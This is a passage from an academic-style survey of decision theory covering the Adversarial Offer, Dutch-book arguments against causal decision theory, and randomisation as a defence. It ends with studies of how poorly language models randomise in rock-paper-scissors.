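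The argument seems to extend easily to an idealized human buyer who keeps reconsidering until he is evenly divided between the two boxes. If nothing the seller knows helps her predict his final choice, she is right only half the time. With $3 in the boxes, she then loses an average of 50 cents per sale, so CDT was right that a box was worth its price.

But real buyers stop deliberating early or favour one box, and a seller can profit from knowing that a buyer leans even 55 to 45. The defence is weaker still for programs. Neal stipulates that the participants are human, and doubts that anyone could simulate a wavering person well enough, because tiny errors in the simulation would grow. An exact copy of a deterministic program, given the same input, has no such errors, so it wavers as the original does and chooses the same box.

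### Is the sale outside CDT's scope?

A causalist might grant that the sale could happen but deny that it is a fair test of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to objecting that a car shouldn't be judged by how it drives underwater. They see little to say against this position, but they expect few decision theorists to want it, because the sale is very similar to Newcomb's problem, which causalists use to show what is good about their theory. If CDT doesn't cover the sale, we still need a theory that does, because predictable agents will have to decide what to do when someone makes them the offer.

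Spencer and Wells propose a principled boundary. They think an agent should follow CDT only when she can know which option has the highest CDT value, and would still know this after learning that she will choose it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test. No option passes it in the Frustrater or the Adversarial Offer, so the CDT values there are no guide to what she should do. On this view, one can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still take the envelope in the Frustrater.

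Spencer and Wells's view requires them to give up causal dominance, the principle that you should never choose an option when another would certainly have paid more. Their example is the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't choose. He is 90% accurate when she uses her right hand but only 50% accurate when she uses her left. Pressing with the right hand also earns a $5 bonus. Whichever button she presses with her left hand, pressing it with her right would have earned $5 more. Yet agents who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, and Spencer and Wells say she should use her left.

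We also need to know what an agent should do when CDT makes no recommendation, and in those cases it is hard to keep both of their verdicts. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems. The envelope again holds $40, but the boxes now share $200, which the predictor arranges to frustrate the agent as before. The agent's fourth option is to pay $20 for the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expects her to pay. If both predictors are perfect, someone who pays ends up with $60, someone who takes the envelope for free gets $40, and someone who takes a box gets nothing.

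EDT recommends paying, and CDT recommends taking a box. But it seems that someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and takes the envelope in the Frustrater ought to take the envelope without paying. Paying wastes $20 on getting good news, and the boxes are still as frustrating as before. No weighted average of the EDT and CDT values ranks taking the envelope without paying first. Two theories built partly to deliver both the Newcomb and Frustrater verdicts don't rank it first either, since Gallow's recommends a box and Spencer's own recommends paying.

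### Can a causalist accept the loss?

One can accept all this and still say that the buyer did nothing wrong. He bought a box that was worth at least $1.50 given his beliefs, and it turned out to be worth less than that. Solomon makes this argument about the Frustrater. To argue that agents should take the envelope whatever their attitude to risk, one has to appeal to how little box-takers collect on average. That average uses the probability of each prediction *given the choice*, and causalists already reject that basis for choosing.

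Walking away also looks like a mistake to the buyer. If he is sure he will do it, he thinks it 75% likely that both boxes are full, so he expects that buying one would earn him a profit of at least $1.25.

These points show that a causalist can accept the loss without contradicting himself, but the buyer still loses money on average. Causalists and evidentialists both predict this loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the seller expects to gain 25 cents whichever theory she follows. A causalist watching the sale would also expect the buyer to lose, as would the buyer himself a moment after paying. Buying looks profitable only to the buyer, and only while he is choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

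### Judging each box by its worst case

The proof that CDT recommends buying assumes that the buyer assigns an exact probability to each prediction, and perhaps he shouldn't. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, borrows an example from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. A box holds coloured balls, some with red spots. You know that exactly three are blue and that one of those three has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the chance that it has a spot is one third, but you don't know how likely a spot is overall. Similarly, the buyer knows how likely B1 is to be empty if he buys it, but his evidence doesn't settle how likely it is to be empty overall.

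In that case, Borchert argues, CDT doesn't recommend buying, because the CDT values are undefined. If the buyer makes up exact probabilities anyway and loses money, Borchert blames the probabilities.

The exact probabilities can matter even if every possible assignment makes some box look better than buying nothing. Suppose there are three boxes in a row. The middle one holds $9, one of the outer boxes holds $10, and the other is empty. Some box always holds more than the middle one, but the middle one is still the sensible choice if you don't know which outer box has the $10.

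Joyce would say that the buyer can get exact probabilities by deliberating until he is evenly divided. Borchert replies that this lets the buyer reason from "I will probably take this box" to "I should take the other one", which looks like a fallacy even with a belief about the money as an intermediate step. Joyce thinks the belief about the money justifies the conclusion. Borchert admits that the objection isn't decisive.

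Silence is not much help to a buyer who has to answer the seller, so he needs another rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he keep a set of probability assignments and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. Suppose his set contains an assignment on which the seller is 75% likely to have predicted B1 and 25% likely to have predicted B2, and another with these figures reversed:

| | Probably predicted B1 | Probably predicted B2 | Worst case |
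|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rule that leads the buyer to decline the offer still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If his probability that the opaque box contains the million ranges from 1% to 99%, his lowest expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

This repair is the more promising one, but it works only if the buyer's set of probabilities is wide enough. A box costs $1 and may hold $3, so he refuses both only if the lowest probability of finding money in each is under one third. If his probabilities range only from 40% to 60%, each box has a worst-case expected gain of 3 × 0.4 − 1 = $0.20, so he buys one and still loses 25 cents on average.

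One natural choice is to extend the buyer's set of probabilities as far as what he would believe if he were sure of buying each box. His worst-case expected payoff from a box then equals the seller's average gain with the sign reversed, so he refuses every offer that would profit her. This protects him however accurate her predictions are and however she fills the boxes. But the width of his set now depends on probabilities conditional on his choice, which a causal decision theorist was not supposed to need.

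The rule has drawbacks in other situations. Suppose an ordinary seller with no powers of prediction has put $3 in one of two boxes, and the buyer can't tell which. The buyer's set of probabilities for each box may run from 0% to 100%. He then refuses to pay $1 for either box, although he could do well by picking one at random. Borchert notes that the rule can also lead people to refuse new information in a way that seems problematic. A less cautious rule, which allows any option that is best on at least one probability assignment in the set, doesn't protect the buyer, because buying nothing isn't best on any of them.

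### Risk aversion

Solomon suspects that the envelope in the Frustrater appeals to ordinary caution, since it is a sure thing and the boxes are gambles. To show how a causalist could allow for such caution, Solomon uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. You start with an option's worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-neutral agent, the weight is the chance itself, p. A cautious agent might use p², so that a chance of one half gets a weight of one quarter.

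Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% likely that he predicted each box. By her estimate, box A has a 75% chance of giving her at least $50 and a 25% chance of giving her $100. She is cautious and squares these probabilities, so the box is worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = $31.25 to her. That is less than $40, so she takes the envelope. If she deliberates to equilibrium against a 90% accurate predictor, she becomes about 85% confident that she will take it. Causalists who think such caution is irrational can dismiss the envelope's appeal as a mistake, and Solomon is neutral between the two replies.

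The protection is much weaker in the Adversarial Offer. If P is the buyer's probability that a box is full, the box is worth −1 + 3P² to him. At P = 0.5 that is −$0.25, so he walks away. But the more he expects to walk away, the more likely he thinks the boxes are to be full, and once P rises above about 58% he wants to buy again. If the seller is 75% accurate and her mistakes fall evenly, he reaches equilibrium when he thinks he has only about a 5% chance of walking away.

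The seller can also put more money in the boxes. The buyer always thinks at least one of the two boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. If he squares his probabilities, he values that box at −1 + F/4 or more, where F is the number of dollars in a full box, so he buys whenever F is above 4, whatever he believes. A seller who is 90% accurate can use $5 and still make 50 cents a sale on average. His caution raises the accuracy she needs for a guaranteed, profitable sale from just over 50% to just over 75%.

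Adding more boxes lowers the accuracy she needs again. With ten, he must think some box is at least 90% likely to be full, which he weights at 0.81, so she needs to be right only a little more than 19% of the time. At 30% accuracy, she can put $1.30 in each box she fills and make an average of 9 cents a sale. A very slight advantage over guessing no longer guarantees that she can sell to him at a profit, but predicting twice as well as guessing does.

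## Versions in which the loss is certain

A causalist can dismiss the buyer's expected loss in the Adversarial Offer, because causalists and evidentialists calculate expectations differently. They can't disagree about a loss that happens whatever the boxes contain. The causalist's favourite argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. It is therefore awkward for her if following CDT leaves her 20 cents poorer whatever the predictor did, when she could have kept the money.

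With a perfect predictor, the Adversarial Offer would already be a Dutch book, since the buyer would always pay a dollar for an empty box. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a Dutch book that works with a predictor that is 75% accurate. The buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he makes it, so the seller could offer to take the box back for a small fee. But a buyer who knows about this offer may foresee that he would accept it, and so not buy the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra offer before the sale.

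### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and fills the boxes as before. She will offer him the boxes on Tuesday at $1 each. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents, and she hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept. The buyer knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

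| What the buyer does | What he gets |
|---|---|
| Pays the fee on Monday | −$0.20 for certain |
| Declines, then buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 on average |
| Declines, then buys nothing | $0 for certain |

The last row is better than the first, but he can't choose it on Monday. He can only decline the fee, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy a box, because he will expect at least one to contain more than it costs.

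CDT treats the act the buyer is now choosing differently from every other act, including his own later ones. On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is something he has to forecast, so he uses all his evidence about it. Whichever box he buys will probably be empty, so he values declining to pay at −$0.25 and paying at −$0.20, and he pays.

Paying is sensible, given what he would otherwise do. The seller would even prefer him not to pay the 20 cents, since she makes 25 cents on average from a sale. He loses money because he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. Someone who followed CDT on Monday but knew that he would follow EDT on Tuesday would foresee buying nothing and keep his 20 cents.

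A weaker predictor makes the certain loss smaller but doesn't remove it. If the seller is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box she fills, then on Monday the buyer expects to lose 5.5 cents on Tuesday, so she can charge him five cents to cancel.

Oesterheld and Conitzer let a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. The seller never looks inside, so she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, yet the buyer still pays. This change is meant to meet the possible objection that a bookmaker who knows more than her customer hasn't made a genuine Dutch book.

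### A ticket on survival

A bookmaker can similarly offer the traveller in Death in Damascus a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He must choose a city and decide whether to buy the ticket in a single act. Suppose he has deliberated until he is evenly divided between the cities. He thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either, so the ticket is worth $5.50 to him and CDT recommends buying it.

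Once he has chosen, he can use his choice as evidence of what Death predicted. If Death never errs, he now thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent, losing 99 cents overall. If Death's predictions are only 99% accurate, the ticket is still worth 11 cents to him, so the bookmaker must pay 12 cents and makes 88. Fusco describes the general pattern behind this price change in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. Once agents update on what they have done, their credences about what the act would bring about become ordinary probabilities given the act.

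The traveller might foresee the resale and refuse the ticket. Abram Demski avoids this problem in *Dutch-Booking CDT* with a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the traveller survives. After the choice, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay her 3 if he survives. She makes this offer whether or not he bought the ticket, and he will accept it either way, so foreseeing it gives him no reason to refuse the ticket. If he buys the ticket, the two payouts of 3 cancel and he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives.

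The bookmaker has to get the timing right. If she had offered the ticket an hour earlier, as a separate purchase, he would have forecast his own journey as an outsider would, concluded that he was almost certain to die, and kept his dollar.

### A recipe for other problems

A commenter on Demski's post doubted that the trick would work outside the Death in Damascus problem. In one example, an agent slightly prefers the left-hand path and would take the right-hand one mainly if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits. Going right is then a sign of damage but doesn't cause it. A bet that pays the agent for going right undamaged could make going right the better option, so that going right would no longer be a sign of damage.

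Demski answered by reversing the order, so that the bookmaker sells a bet before the decision and buys it back during the decision. This gives a general recipe. Take an act that the agent has some chance of choosing, and let C be its expected value according to CDT and E its expected value according to EDT. Suppose C is larger. The bookmaker sells a contract that is void unless the agent does the act. If the agent does it, she pays C minus whatever the act turns out to yield. (If that is negative, the agent pays her.)

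Before the decision, the contract is worth

P(act) × (C − E)

which is positive, so the agent will buy it at a low enough price. During the decision, the agent judges the act by its causal value, so the contract is worth C − C = 0 if it does the act. If it does anything else, the contract is void. Either way, the agent gains by selling the contract back for half what it paid. If E is larger than C, the bookmaker reverses the payments. She doesn't need to know what the agent will choose.

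Suppose the traveller values survival at $10, Death's predictions are 99% accurate, and the traveller is equally likely to choose Aleppo or Damascus. For going to Aleppo, C is $5 and E is 10 cents. The contract pays his heirs $5 if he goes to Aleppo and dies, and costs him $5 if he goes and survives. Before choosing, he expects it to pay $4.90 on average if he goes, and he has a 50% chance of going, so he values it at $2.45 and buys it for $2. While choosing, he thinks he is equally likely to live or die in Aleppo, so he values the contract at nothing and sells it for $1, losing $1 wherever he goes.

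The recipe can also work in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a two-boxer thinks there is a 1% chance that she will take one box, and the predictor is 99% accurate. One-boxing then has a causal value of $19,800 and an evidential value of $990,000. A contract on the difference is worth $9,702 to her beforehand and nothing while she is choosing. But if she is certain she will take both boxes, the contract is worth nothing to her from the start, so she won't buy it.

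The reason for her uncertainty also matters. If the 1% is the chance that her hand will slip after she has decided, the contract is still valuable while she is deciding, because it covers slips, so she has no reason to sell it cheaply. The recipe works only if the agent is unsure what she will *choose*. A two-boxer who understands her own reasoning can easily be sure, but the traveller can't, because being sure of either city gives him a reason to choose the other.

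Demski concludes that causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act with nonzero probability. A causalist could accept this without becoming an evidentialist, but would need a notion of causation broad enough to include the link between an agent and its predictor.

### Different times, different standpoints

All these schemes use at least two offers, made at different times. Defenders of CDT mainly reply that judgments made at different times needn't be consistent with each other. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist would pay to be bound to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because the predictor would then put a million dollars in the box. After the examination, she takes both boxes if she isn't bound. This isn't odd, because she could affect the contents before the examination but not after it.

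An agent who follows EDT has a similar change of mind when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, she would pay to be bound to one-boxing, because the commitment is evidence that the boxes contain more money. Once she has seen the contents, she takes both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both defences but deny that they cover the opt-out case. The causalist changes her mind because the predictor has examined her, and the evidentialist because she has looked in the boxes. In the opt-out case, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and between Monday and Tuesday the buyer learns nothing about the boxes and loses no influence over them. The only difference is that a future choice has become a present one. Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, also blames the idea that agents have a special view of their own contemplated acts that lets them ignore evidence any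 observer would use.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks this difference is enough. He argues that you can control only what you do now, so you should treat your future acts like another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but this doesn't show that either chose badly, since neither could choose for both. Similarly, a different sequence of choices may have been better even if neither choice you made was a mistake. Ahmed had argued that the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing should apply to sequences too. Schwarz replies that this reasoning tells you to make the best of the situation you are in, which doesn't include sequences you can't bring about.

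Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, more generally rejects arguments that infer what is rational to believe or prefer from how rational agents behave over time. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions used to charge CDT and EDT with inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. If so, inconsistency over time is not enough to single out CDT. But a theory can be inconsistent over time without leading an agent to pay 20 cents for nothing, so the opt-out case still needs a separate answer.

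### Does CDT really tell him to buy?

*More troublesome sequential choices* gives such an answer by disputing the premise about Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the beliefs he has before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that allows only ratifiable choices. On that version, the buyer has no ratifiable choice, so he should remain undecided.

If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer expects to profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay the fee on Monday. He also does better than an evidentialist, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. One could then say that buying nothing is still the best option, which removes the Monday problem, or that rationality doesn't settle what he should do. In the second case, a buyer who expects to buy a box anyway should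 pay the fee, but only to protect himself from a purchase that CDT never endorsed.

This means CDT doesn't recommend the sequence that loses money, but the buyer is still unprotected unless he has a reason to refuse both boxes on Tuesday. If CDT makes no recommendation, that reason has to come from outside CDT.

### A swap that always looks worthwhile

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes a case in which CDT's later advice is perfectly stable. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C. Their contents depend on which box a predictor, who is right 80% of the time, expected you to end up with:

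| Predicted box | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

You ask an assistant to fetch A. The assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, but won't bring C. If you stick with A, A is worth $0 on average and B is worth $70. If you switch to B, B is worth $0 on average and A is worth −$70. B looks $70 better either way, so you should pay the $60 according to CDT. If you had first asked for B, the assistant would have offered you C for $60, and if you had first asked for C, it would have offered you A for $60.

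You therefore lose $60 on average. With a perfect predictor, you lose exactly $60 every time. Even with an imperfect one, you are certain to end up $60 worse off than if you had asked for your final box at the start and refused to swap.

Schwarz finds this more troubling than the opt-out case, since he can't say that CDT makes no recommendation about the swap. He replies that the game favours evidentialists. If the predictor is perfect, A contains $0 for evidentialists who begin with it, because they will keep it, and a $100 debt for causalists who begin with it, because they will swap. But Schwarz admits that causalists don't strictly have worse options at the start, since the three boxes contain the same three amounts for everybody. This makes the excuse weaker than it is in Newcomb's problem.

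Gallow, who defends a revised form of CDT, accepts the loss and calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Your earlier and later selves each choose rationally but do badly together because they can't coordinate. Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons needs people with different aims, whereas both selves want the same total.

### When the two selves agree

Selves with the same aim can still come into conflict if they have different beliefs. Spencer shows this in *An argument against causal decision theory* with a variant of Ahmed's insurance problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it with $10. The box contains $50 if a 90% accurate predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. Before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or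 loses $25.

Suppose she begins by thinking that the two predictions are equally likely. Her later self will also know which option she took. In each cell, the first number is the value of the whole plan to the earlier self and the second is its value to the later self:

| | Bet that it was right | Bet that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Opaque box and $10 | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

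This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent's earlier and later selves. The earlier self prefers to take the $10 as well, whatever the later self does, and the later self prefers to bet that the prediction was right, whatever the earlier self did. Together these choices lose $15 for certain, although another pair would have made $25 for certain. Spencer thinks both selves choose rationally, so an avoidable sure loss doesn't by itself refute CDT.

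The loss also depends on what she initially expects to do. If she were sure she would take only the opaque box, she would value that option at $55 and have no reason to change her mind. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses a similar case of Ahmed's and argues that an agent should settle on the best stable option, which avoids the loss.

Spencer's own argument against CDT uses a case called Two Rooms, sometimes called Two Doors. Room 1 contains $35. Room 2 contains the Frustrater's game, with its two boxes and $40 envelope. An agent who knows she follows CDT expects that in Room 2 she would take a box and probably find it empty, so she chooses Room 1, although she could have entered Room 2 and taken the $40.

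This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. A rational agent should prefer a choice that includes a sure $40 to one in which every option pays $35. She would prefer $40 to $35 if those were the only amounts on offer, and extra options can't hurt someone who is certain to choose well. But they can hurt someone who expects to choose badly, and Spencer thinks the causalist is in that situation. Choosing Room 1 is a reasonable precaution against what she would do in Room 2.

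Here a conflict between the earlier and later selves can't explain the loss. If both think that the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both value a plan to take a box at $50 and a plan to take the envelope at $40. Both prefer every plan that involves Room 2 to $35, yet she goes into Room 1.

The same is true of the opt-out case. If the buyer thinks on Monday that the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, then under CDT a plan to decline the fee and buy B1 is worth 50 cents, and a plan to decline and buy nothing is worth zero. Both are better than losing 20 cents, and his Tuesday self agrees. So the comparison with two prisoners, which works well for the insurance problem, doesn't explain why he pays.

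Solomon disputes the premise that a causalist will take a box in Room 2. A cautious causalist may prefer the envelope, and if she knows this, she will be willing to go in. But this defence works only if she is nearly certain that she will take the envelope, and Solomon's cautious agent, facing a 90% accurate Frustrater, is only about 85% likely to take it. She therefore has about a 13% chance of taking a box and finding it empty. The same caution that favours the envelope makes her give this risk extra weight, so she values Room 2 at about $30 and takes the $35 instead.

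## Randomising as a defence

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer in the original sale has no coin whose result the seller can't predict. With such a coin, he can expect a profit. Suppose he tosses it to decide which box to buy. If the seller predicted B1, only B2 holds $3, and he buys B2 half the time. The same reasoning applies if she predicted B2. Either way, his average profit is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, whereas a buyer whose choice she predicts correctly 75% of the time loses $0.25 on average. If she predicted no purchase, both boxes hold $3 and he makes $2.

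The seller can't fix this by changing how much money she puts in. To be sure that CDT recommends buying, she must put more than $2 in each box she fills, and a buyer who chooses by tossing a coin profits on average from any amount over $2. With ten boxes, the buyer can use a fair ten-sided die instead.

The coin has to be unpredictable, though. If the seller predicts it correctly with probability r, the buyer's average profit on $3 boxes is 3(1 − r) − 1, which is positive only while r is below two thirds. If the seller put less money in the boxes, she could profit from even a small advantage in predicting the coin.

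### Why CDT never prefers the coin

A causal decision theorist values the coin toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth. The earlier buyer, who thinks B1 is 40% likely to be full and B2 70%, expects profits of $0.20 from B1 and $1.10 from B2, so he expects $0.65 from the toss. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers, so he never values the toss above the better box, and he values them equally only when both boxes look equally good.

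In a tie, CDT permits the toss but doesn't require it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer can follow CDT and settle every tie alphabetically, which leaves him as easy to exploit as before. The seller may also be able to prevent the tie by always putting an extra cent in B1.

In 2014, Ahmed turned this feature of CDT into an argument against it. In his case, Dicing with Death, the traveller in Damascus meets a merchant who offers to toss a fair coin for a small fee and send him to whichever city it picks. Death can predict whether the traveller will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, works through the numbers. If survival is worth 10 and the fee is 1, the average payoffs are:

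| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the traveller believes about where Death will be, the CDT values of staying and going add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin is worth only 4, and would be worth less than 5 even if the fee were a penny, so CDT never recommends it. Under EDT, with 99% accurate predictions, each city is worth 0.1 and the coin is still worth 4, so the traveller should pay for it. Ahmed thinks paying is the only rational choice and concludes that CDT is false.

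### Can the causalist randomise for free?

One reply is that the traveller doesn't need to buy the merchant's coin. A causal decision theorist who keeps deliberating ends up evenly divided between the cities, and something other than reasoning has to settle where he goes. The philosopher William Harper described such a person as having reasoned himself into becoming a chance device. If Death can't predict what that device will do, the traveller's choice is already unpredictable and buying a coin would waste his money. Lu adds that he could also toss the coin he was going to pay with.

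Ahmed has to assume, then, that Death can predict how an undecided traveller breaks the tie but can't predict the merchant's coin. Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper, compares this assumption with the alternatives. These are the average payoffs if Death predicts perfectly whatever he can predict:

| What Death can foresee | Causalist who stays undecided | Evidentialist |
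|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidentialist does better only when Death can foresee how the traveller will break a tie but not how the coin will land. Lu doubts that this combination makes sense. Death might extrapolate from the traveller's past habits, but nobody has a track record of fleeing from Death. Or he might simulate the traveller's reasoning, but that would show him only that the options are tied, not which one the traveller will pick.

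It is quite ordinary for a seller to be able to predict a software buyer's decisions but not its random numbers, though it is reasonable to doubt that this could happen with a person. A seller who runs a copy of a deterministic buyer also sees how it breaks ties, but the copy doesn't include a random-number generator on another machine.

When Death can foresee only the tie-break, Schwarz gives the same answer as for the opt-out sale, that neither a definite choice nor indecision is stable. Someone sure of paying for the coin would notice that he could walk straight to Aleppo with the same even chance of survival and keep the fee. To make this seem less perverse, Schwarz supposes that the traveller must give up his arms for the coin, which gives anyone who expects to toss it an obvious reason to set off without tossing.

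That advice fails once he follows it, however, because Death will have predicted that he would set off without tossing the coin. Schwarz again allows that CDT might recommend nothing, or might have an extra rule for picking the best of the unstable choices. That rule would pick the coin toss here, so a causalist who accepts it can agree with Ahmed about what to do.

Lu instead defends refusing the coin, using a comparison with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles until the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that randomises her shot but leaves a small scar. She should use it, because it removes the information the goalkeeper relies on. But if the goalkeeper makes his prediction when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would only give her a scar. In Lu's view, people who want the traveller to pay are confusing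 this second case with the first.

The comparison explains why a causalist sees no point in the coin, but it is less convincing as a defence of refusing to use one, because the goalkeeper with his eyes shut still saves 99% of ordinary shots and only half of the randomised ones. Anyone betting on the kicker would want her to use the gadget. Lu accepts that causalists will do badly here, if the case is possible at all, and blames their situation.

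### Sellers who penalise coin-tossers

Suppose that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer tosses a coin whenever the boxes look equally good. The seller can't predict how the coin will land, but she may be able to predict that he will toss it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she expects him to randomise. When she is right, he pays a dollar for an empty box.

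This makes randomising a bad idea, but it doesn't guarantee her a sale. In the original version, CDT always recommended buying because at least one box had to be full. Now both may be empty. Let s be the buyer's probability that she expected him to randomise. His probabilities for the two boxes being full now add up to at least 1 − s, so he must give at least one of them a probability of (1 − s)/2 or more of holding $3. Since a box costs $1, that guarantees a purchase only if s is less than one third. If s is higher, CDT may tell him not to buy.

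The seller could respond by putting more money in the boxes. A buyer who is 60% sure that both boxes are empty must still give one of them at least a 20% chance of being full, so $5.50 would tempt him. But she would have to know how suspicious he is. She might also have to predict his purchases with more than about 82% accuracy to make a profit, compared with just over 50% in the original sale.

A simpler method works much better. The seller fills the boxes as usual, watches the buyer, and empties both if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now *causes* the boxes to be empty, and CDT takes the effects of an act into account. If she always notices, he loses $1 by tossing and then buying, so he won't toss. He is then back in the original sale, where CDT recommends buying a box, and he loses 25 cents on average.

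The seller can deter a CDT buyer from tossing a coin even if she rarely notices tosses. Under CDT, tossing is never better than choosing the better-looking box, so any chance of being caught makes it strictly worse. Suppose she notices only one toss in ten. A buyer who tosses anyway still makes an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.35, but CDT recommends choosing a box without tossing, which loses an average of 25 cents.

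A causalist may find it far-fetched that the seller can tell whether the buyer is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this is harder than predicting an ordinary choice. It could be easier with an AI agent, since a seller who runs the agent's trading platform may be able to see which tools the agent calls, including any random number generator.

Theories that allow only ratifiable choices don't avoid the problem either. With an unpredictable coin and no penalty, tossing it is the buyer's only ratifiable option. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss the coin, a buyer who is sure he will toss it expects them to be empty and would rather not buy. The theorist could insist that the buyer must be able to hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well say such predictors are impossible.

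### How language models play rock-paper-scissors

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The draw makes the agent unpredictable only if the model spreads its probability over several choices. If the model gives 99% to one box, the agent is nearly as predictable as a deterministic program.

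An agent can defend itself by randomising only if it sees that randomness would help and can then either produce a random choice in its own text or call a tool that supplies a random number. These are separate abilities, and a count of the agent's choices doesn't show which one is missing.

Many of the experiments use rock-paper-scissors. Its only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. An early test of GPT-4o mini in *Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) found its choices "not very stochastic".

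Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, asked 20 models to work out the equilibrium and then make a move, in 100 separate games each. Every model correctly said it should play each move a third of the time, but none did. The study scores the gap from 0, for perfectly even play, to 0.667, for always choosing the same move. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to even play, at 0.107. GPT-4o scored 0.163, o1 0.203, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.637 and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.667.

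GPT-4o's moves also depended on the order in which the prompt listed them. The table gives its choices over 1,000 games for three of the orders. The last column shows the average points per round that an opponent would gain by always playing paper, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Order in the prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 43.2% | 39.4% | 17.4% | 0.26 |
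| Paper, rock, scissors | 75.2% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 0.60 |
| Scissors, rock, paper | 91.7% | 7.4% | 0.9% | 0.91 |

This puts a buyer at a disadvantage, because the seller usually writes the offer and can list the boxes in whichever order makes the buyer most predictable. Renaming the options doesn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues replaced the three moves with meaningless strings of letters, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the first on the list, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the middle one. Raising the temperature didn't solve it either. Across six temperature settings, GPT-4o chose rock 64% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose paper every time. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was much further from choosing the three moves equally often than the 8-billion one.

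Models can look far more random over a series of rounds. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had models play 24 rounds in a row, so that each could see its earlier choices. The models were several versions of Claude Sonnet from 3.5 to 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. When they played each other, most chose the three moves about equally often.

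The experimenters then tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. This changes the equilibrium to playing scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, but many of the models still played each move about a third of the time. An opponent who always plays paper against an even mixture wins two thirds of a point per round on average. These models seem to have remembered the answer to the familiar game without working out why it was right.

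### Seeing that randomness would help

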